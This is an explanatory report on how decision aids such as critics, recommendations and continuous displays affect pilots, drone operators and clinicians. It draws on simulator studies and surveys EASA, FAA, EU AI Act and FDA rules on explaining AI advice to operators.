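Finding a fault often takes less knowledge than finding the best answer. For example, a critic for diversions could contain the rule "if a large airport closes, ask whether the alternate has room". When the pilot bound for Hamburg entered Hanover as the alternate, the critic could display that question without any traffic data. A ranking aid would need that data to move Hanover down its list. Somebody would still have to think of the rule beforehand, but a designer can add one after a single bad experience without modelling air traffic across northern Germany.

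The best-known evidence for critics comes from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack transfused cells. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who had a critic with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). This strongly suggests that a critic is better than no help, but the study doesn't show whether a critic is better than a recommendation, because neither group received recommendations.

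A critic can also make people less careful if they take its silence as approval. The prescribing alerts described earlier work much like critics, because they comment on the doctor's own choice of medicines. Students overlooked more mistakes when the alerts failed to flag them than when there were no alerts, even though the students had made the first plan themselves.

Some of the pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the aid would show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided. One compared this to a captain who wants an independent opinion and so avoids naming an airport until the first officer has suggested one. The pilot can then check their own judgement against the aid's recommendation, but gets no help from the aid in forming that judgement.

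### Support before the emergency

During a normal flight, pilots keep track of the airports they could divert to if something went wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed a display to support this habit. It shows a table of airports throughout the flight and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but it never recommends an airport. In an emergency, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the highlights change to suit it. For instance, a 16-knot crosswind may matter only after an engine failure.

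Each of the 32 pilots in their simulator study used one of four versions of the aid, with eight pilots per version. The table compares how the groups handled the closure of Hamburg and the engine failure near Geneva.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with the plain table |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
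| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

For Hanover, only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that recommendations narrow pilots' thinking than that continuous support broadens it. Two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had begun by setting the recommendations aside and coming up with their own options.

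The highlights influenced pilots too. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the highlighted display marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table treated the wet runway as unimportant, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many of those with highlights also thought it harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said the red was why they had looked at Hanover. A designer has to judge what matters when deciding what to highlight, and a pilot may absorb that judgement without noticing.

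Preparation helped most clearly when the passenger had a heart attack. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

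The benefit depended on whether pilots had prepared for the emergency. After the engine failed, they spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had flown further and their understanding of the situation was out of date. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly been preparing for an urgent landing, which was not what they needed.

Much of the aid's value may have come from gathering information in one place rather than from recommendations or highlights. Thirty of the 32 pilots said its greatest benefit was the quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several sources. The plain table also provided this overview. The pilots who used the table avoided Hanover most often, but they were the slowest to decide after the engine failure.

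### What operators lose without a recommendation

Gegoff and colleagues measured how much removing recommendations hurt performance in the missions with uninhabited vehicles. Each of 142 students completed 120 missions, 60 with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw only the map and the weights. A second group also saw the system's scores for each vehicle, and a third saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

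| | With recommendation | Without recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen, all students | 89% | 85% |
| Right vehicle chosen, students who saw scores | 91% | 86% |
| Time per correct decision, all students | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Time per correct decision, students who saw scores | 17.0 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Correctly judged whether the system's information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

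Without recommendations, students were slightly better at judging whether the system's information was accurate, which suggests that they examined it more closely. The difference was statistically significant but only one percentage point. But students chose more accurately and more quickly with recommendations. They were also right more often than the 82.5% of the time they would have been by always accepting the advice.

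The scores significantly improved choices only when a recommendation accompanied them. But the difference between their effect with and without a recommendation was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that such information needs a recommendation to be useful. Students who saw the full calculation were also faster, taking 15.7 seconds per correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only the final scores.

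These missions favour recommendations because the students have no outside knowledge, so a recommendation gives them a useful second opinion on a calculation. At Hanover, a recommendation led pilots to rely less on outside knowledge they needed.

Operators may also prefer a recommendation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, related to the one for airliners, and it also relies on tables of costs. Before a collision becomes imminent, it uses yellow bands around a compass to show the remote pilot which headings to avoid. An experimental alternative plans a complete route past the other aircraft and displays it on the map. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed videos of both systems to nine professional remote pilots. Eight preferred the one that planned a route, and the ninth had no preference.

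The pilots rated the route system as more competent and more trustworthy, but they did not understand the traffic significantly better with it. They picked the correct drawing of the two aircraft's tracks 81% of the time with the route and 78% with the bands. They could generally see why the bands appeared where they did, but often not how avoiding them would get the drone safely past the other aircraft. A heading that is safe at the moment may not take the drone past. In one video, the drone turned away from the bands, turned back when they receded, and repeated this until it was flying alongside the other aircraft, still unable to cross its path. With the route system, the drone turned right early and passed 1.3 nautical miles behind the other aircraft.

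This was not a fair test of leaving the decision to the pilot, because the nine pilots could not fly the drone. A simulated pilot flew it and always turned to the nearest edge of the bands. Some of the real pilots said they would have turned right, towards the far edge, much earlier. The two systems also used different algorithms, and only the route system took the aircraft's intended routes into account, though a display of safe options could do so too. Stroeve and colleagues say ACAS Xu might do better in other encounters, since they used only two.

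Even if pilots liked them, bands would make a system harder to test in simulation, because engineers have to predict what pilots will do with it. A pilot who agrees to fly a recommended route has little room to vary it, whereas bands leave many possible turns. The more freedom operators have, the less certain engineers can be about how safe the system will be in use.

### Matching the design to the task

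None of these experiments compared all four designs on the same task, so choosing between them takes some judgement. Most of the designs are too slow for the final seconds before a possible collision. A pilot who has five seconds to start following an RA cannot form a plan and wait for comments on it, and the two aircraft may have to coordinate their manoeuvres, so a command suits this task.

Status displays suit problems where the operator knows the right response to each condition and can confirm the condition another way. Icing is such a problem if pilots have trained for it. Pilots without that training may not know what to do with the information, and a command could mislead them even more.

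Operators can use a solution-space display when they have more time. In earlier simulations cited by Stroeve and colleagues, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to the bands, including time to consult air traffic control. Controllers often have minutes, and the main limits on their choices are distances and speeds that a computer can draw. The display is less suitable when a safe first move can leave the operator with no safe options later, unless it also shows what would come next. It would not have helped at Hanover unless somebody had included the airport's capacity among the limits.

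A critic makes sense when the operator has to produce a plan anyway and has time to change it, as in prescribing, laboratory diagnosis and flight planning before departure. It works best if designers can list common faults more easily than they can define the best plan. The operator also needs to know which faults it checks for, so as not to assume that a plan that draws no warnings has no faults.

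Continuous support suits work such as most airline flights, where long periods of routine may end in a rare, urgent decision. Pilots can learn the display and consider their options while nothing is wrong. They still need a quick way to update their understanding of the situation if the emergency differs from the one they expected.

Recommendations are most useful when there are too many options to search by hand and a computer can measure what makes one better than another, such as fuel use. Even then, the operator can set the priorities first, like the pilots who set limits on turbulence and rain before asking the computer for a route. Setting these limits did not stop three of them from choosing the bad route to San Antonio, because they could not set a limit on how far to trust the forecast.

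## What regulators require operators to be able to check

Regulators also influence these designs, because they decide what designers must show before an aid can enter service. Rules could require that an operator be able to trace the aid's steps, or to check its answer, or only that the operator receive information clear enough to use.

An invented version of the diversion aid makes the rules easier to compare. It displays "Hanover 84, Berlin 79, Dresden 71" and lists the runway, weather and remaining fuel for each airport. Training on records of earlier diversions set its weights. Like the aid in Zhang and colleagues' study, it ignores traffic.

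### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the EU. In Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on AI (2024), EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that detects nearby aircraft |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | An assistant that suggests where to divert |
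| 2A | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks, and the person oversees it | Automatic configuration for landing |
| 2B | The person and the system share the work flexibly and can negotiate | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The system, which the person can override when necessary | One person managing several drones |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for automated information processing that has no direct user and no link to a decision.

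The invented aid belongs at Level 1B because the pilot chooses the airport and carries out the diversion. If the aid also reprogrammed the route when the pilot tapped "accept", it would probably be Level 2, since the person performs every action at Level 1.

The boundary between Levels 1A and 1B matters more for checking. EASA requires no new explanations at Level 1A because it expects these systems to change the operator's work very little. A table of airports with problems highlighted in red could qualify as Level 1A, since it recommends nothing. But in the simulator, a red mark on Berlin's wet runway discouraged some pilots from choosing that airport.

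Issue 2 also covers only machine learning. It would not cover the same aid, with the same scores and blind spot, if an engineer had set the weights by hand. The quality of the training records matters only when the weights are learned, but the pilot would find Hanover just as hard to judge either way.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need from those that pilots, controllers and other end users need. The first group needs detailed insight into how a model behaves, so that they can find bias, link inputs to outputs and identify conditions where it performs poorly. End users need an explanation suited to their current task, because details of a model's inner workings that are very useful to a developer may mean nothing to a pilot.

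For the first group, companies seeking approval should record enough data to reconstruct what went into the system, what came out and how the crew used it. On an aircraft, investigators need this record in a memory unit that can survive a crash. If a crew diverted to Hanover and ran short of fuel while waiting to land, investigators could replay the scores and find that the calculation left out traffic.

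This is the closest EASA comes to requiring tracing, and the pilot does not have to do it. A fault such as the missing traffic may therefore be easy to find only after the flight, unless engineers look for it during development.

### What EASA asks of an explanation for pilots

Under EASA's objective on relevance, an explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful when it helps people check the answer. EASA's definition of explainability, the ability to give people suitable information about how a system produces its results, sounds more like a requirement for tracing.

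EASA suggests six things that an explanation might include:

- the goal of the recommendation
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- its usual reasoning, such as the weight on each factor
- the features of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between safety, cost and operational needs
- the sources of its data.

The weights would help a pilot trace the score of 84, and the data sources would help the pilot check the weather. The fourth item is the most useful at Hanover, because a pilot told that the aid considers "runway, weather and fuel" could notice that traffic is missing. However, EASA offers the list only as a possible first set of criteria, and it asks for the features the system considered, not those it left out.

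An explanation's level of detail should depend on the task, the urgency, and the user's expertise and trust. An experienced pilot may need less detail than a novice, and a long explanation is no use to someone with no time to read it. Adjusting detail to trust is more doubtful. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. But operators who have seen a long run of good advice may most need reminding of what the aid ignores. Giving them less detail would suit their preference but make any error in the advice harder to find.

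Designers can set the level of detail in advance, let users adjust it, or have the system adapt it to the situation. Users should also be able to request an explanation or more detail. Providing these on request saves screen space, but as the vehicle missions showed, users may not ask for more when the stakes are higher.

EASA's treatment of timing begins before the flight, with what pilots learn in training about how an aid works. This helps them interpret the aid later, which EASA calls "latent explainability". For the invented aid, telling pilots in training that the ranking does not account for where other aircraft are going could help more than a chart in the cockpit. However, the pilots in the simulator study had heard something similar, and many still did not think of traffic.

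During flight, the crew should receive information before a decision that affects how they will operate the aircraft. EASA accepts that it can come afterwards in an emergency with no time to read it. For example, a pilot told to climb to avoid a collision needs the instruction at once and can learn the reason later.

The objective on validity is a single sentence requiring the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, but not this one. The objective also doesn't specify whether a valid explanation must be faithful to the computation or give a sound reason for the advice. A list of Hanover's runway, weather and fuel would be faithful to the computation without giving a sound reason for the advice.

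### Warnings outside the operating conditions

The designers of a learned system have to define the conditions in which they expect it to work, called its operational design domain, before it enters service. For the diversion aid, these might include crosswinds up to 35 knots and runways of at least 1,800 metres. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within these limits and follow the pattern the designers assumed, and to estimate its confidence in its output. Users need training in how to respond when the monitor reports a problem, and they need to be warned about unsafe conditions early enough to act.

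Such a monitor could catch errors that a list of reasons would not reveal. If the aid had learned only from flights in light winds, a warning on a stormy night would let the pilot know to rely less on its ranking, even if the pilot didn't understand the aid's weights.

The monitor would probably not raise an alert when Hamburg closed. The wind, runway lengths and fuel would all be ordinary, and the monitor does not measure the one unusual value, the number of aircraft looking for somewhere to land. The designers could make the closure of a major airport one of the limits, which would work much like the critic's rule about alternates.

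### What is binding so far

These objectives are not law. Issue 2 describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. It can still affect how a particular product is certified, because EASA can refer to it in the formal documents it uses to agree on the certification approach with the manufacturer.

EASA is turning these ideas into rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, starting with rules for assistance and human–AI teaming. A second proposal will link these rules to individual fields such as flight operations and air traffic management. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and that as of September EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

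EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* in June and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stored rules or knowledge). As of September, Issue 2 was the latest finished version, and EASA had not turned either of the later documents into final guidance or rules.

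Controllers have less existing law to rely on than pilots. Issue 2 notes that the main European regulation on air traffic management sets no human-factors requirements for equipment design. Anyone who changes the system must assess the safety of the change, including its effect on people, but need not show that a controller can understand an aid's advice.

EASA also limits how much can depend on machine learning. Aircraft engineers assign software an assurance level based on how serious the consequences of an error could be. In Issue 2, EASA says it will initially refuse supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, at the two highest levels. This protects passengers even if nobody in the cockpit notices a mistake, but it also keeps learned aids out of functions where an error could be catastrophic.

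### The pilots' objection to black boxes

Pilots' associations want stricter limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, argues that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and other safety-critical uses. It adds that a system should not be held to a lower standard of control than other equipment because it is labelled "AI". The joint statement *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) also calls for transparent and explainable systems and for pilots to keep full control.

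The industry's reply is less direct. In the same article, CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, describes EASA's proposal as a way to ensure that any AI system meets safety expectations, without prescribing the technology. Under that approach, a manufacturer could justify an opaque model with enough evidence about its data, performance and risks. CAE has had some influence on the proposal because it was in the group that helped EASA develop it, as were Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

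EASA takes a position between the two. It wants companies to make the workings of their models understandable as far as practicable, but accepts that this will not always be possible and asks them to reduce the remaining risk. It also proposes to forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, so that the model in the aircraft stays the one engineers tested.

The pilots' associations have a good case for demanding that engineers and investigators be able to understand a system. That demand is easier to meet and defend than requiring pilots to understand it, because engineers and investigators have the time and tools to find faults that a crew would miss. Requiring pilots to understand every system would rule out some advice that has made flying safer, such as that from collision avoidance systems, whose rules or numerical tables no pilot can follow in flight.

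Some developers still promise pilots reasoning they can trace. Ryan reports that EASA selected FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, designed it to help crews organise information and compare options, and intends crews to be able to trace its reasoning. A pilot may well find such a system easier to question, but tracing its reasoning would not alone reveal that Hanover was full.

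### The flight-deck rule and the American approach

United States regulators already had a rule about equipment that crews find hard to understand, section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations. It covers equipment installed for the flight crew of large aeroplanes. Information must be clear and unambiguous, and crews must be able to use it in a way that suits the urgency of the task. Any behaviour of the equipment that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene. Designers must also help crews manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

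Europe has a matching specification, CS 25.1302. The American rule is law, while the European specification becomes binding on a manufacturer when EASA makes it part of the basis for certifying a particular aircraft type. EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid starting point for Level 1 systems.

"Predictable" means that crews know what the equipment will do in foreseeable circumstances, not that they can reproduce the calculation. In its advisory material on the rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between how equipment behaves and the logic inside it, much of which crews neither know nor need to know. The two easily confused descent modes in the Strasbourg crash are the sort of fault that the rule addresses.

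The invented diversion aid could meet this standard without showing its weights. The standard would be harder to meet if the order of Hanover and Berlin changed whenever a distant third airport left the list, as can happen with the ranking method in the German prototype. A pilot could not predict that change from anything on the screen. Leaving out traffic would not cause this problem, because an aid that always ignores traffic is predictable. The rule covers only installed equipment. Portable tablets come under separate rules for electronic flight bags, which replaced pilots' paper charts and manuals.

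The FAA set out its approach to newer systems in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan, not a regulation. The agency intends to work within existing safety rules where it can, start with lower-risk uses and rely on standards developed with industry. The roadmap distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which need a different kind of assurance. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. Unlike EASA, the FAA does not list objectives for explanations to pilots in its roadmap.

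### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the circumstances in which it could create risks. In the diversion case, the organisation using the system would be the airline. A note in the instructions that the aid ignores traffic could satisfy Article 13, but it would reach the pilot only if the airline passed it on.

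Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. It also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness alone may not prevent errors, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator had been reminded beforehand of the other signs of fire. Neither article requires that users be able to trace the output or confirm that it is correct.

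Both articles apply to civil aviation indirectly. The Act leaves aircraft and their equipment under aviation law. Its Article 108 amends that law so that the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Until the EU adopts such rules, Article 13 does not prohibit a manufacturer from selling a diversion aid that is hard to interpret.

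The EU has also postponed the duties in other industries. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to an amendment in June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Neither date applies to the diversion aid, because its duties would come from the aviation rules.

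### Can a clinician review the basis?

American medical law deals more directly with whether a person can check the advice. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then does not regulate it. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

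The FDA explains the test in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how its logic works and how well it performed in testing. They should also point out gaps in the patient information available to the software, such as missing or unexpected data. Clinicians need enough information to reach their own conclusion and compare it with the software's, but they do not have to repeat the calculation.

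Software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for a possible stroke, remains a medical device however clearly it explains its recommendations. The FDA reasons that people are more likely to accept a recommendation uncritically when they have no time to consider anything else. The 2022 version of the guidance also treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

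Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device and may first require evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, somebody else has to check the software beforehand unless its users can check the advice themselves. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In its 2026 paper, it suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output.

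EASA's exemption depends on verification actually taking place, whereas the American test depends on what the software is intended to make possible. Software could allow an independent review that few users carry out properly. Most of the medical students, for example, opened the drug reference and still missed the real mistake.

### The same aid under each rule

The American clinical test does not apply to aircraft, but its reasoning carries over.

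| Rule | What it would ask of the diversion aid | Kind of demand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's objectives for engineers and investigators | Records of inputs, scores and the crew's use of them | Tracing, but not by the pilot | Guidance |
| EASA's objectives for end users | Reasons that help the pilot judge Hanover, and warnings outside its limits | Checking the answer | Guidance |
| Flight-deck rule | Clear information and consistent behaviour | Usable information | Binding for installed equipment |
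| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions on its limits, and a pilot who can interpret and refuse its advice | Usable information | Indirect, through future aviation rules |
| US clinical test, by analogy | Its inputs, logic, test results and gaps, with time to review them | Checking the answer | Decides whether the FDA regulates medical software |

The score of 84 does little to meet any of these demands. The listed factors help more, because a pilot can check the weather and fuel against other sources. The clinical test comes closest to exposing the fault at Hanover, since a developer who followed the FDA's advice would have to consider what information the aid lacks. But the advice concerns gaps in the data about a case, and a developer who had never thought of traffic would not list it.

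Only some of the rules give a different result when the crew has little time. The crew bound for Hamburg would have time to review the basis for a recommendation, but a crew with a heart-attack patient on board might not. By the FDA's reasoning, the same aid could therefore pass the test on the first flight and fail it on the second. EASA would have the aid shorten or delay its explanation for the second crew. The FDA's approach would rely instead on testing the aid before it enters service, as engineers already do for collision avoidance.
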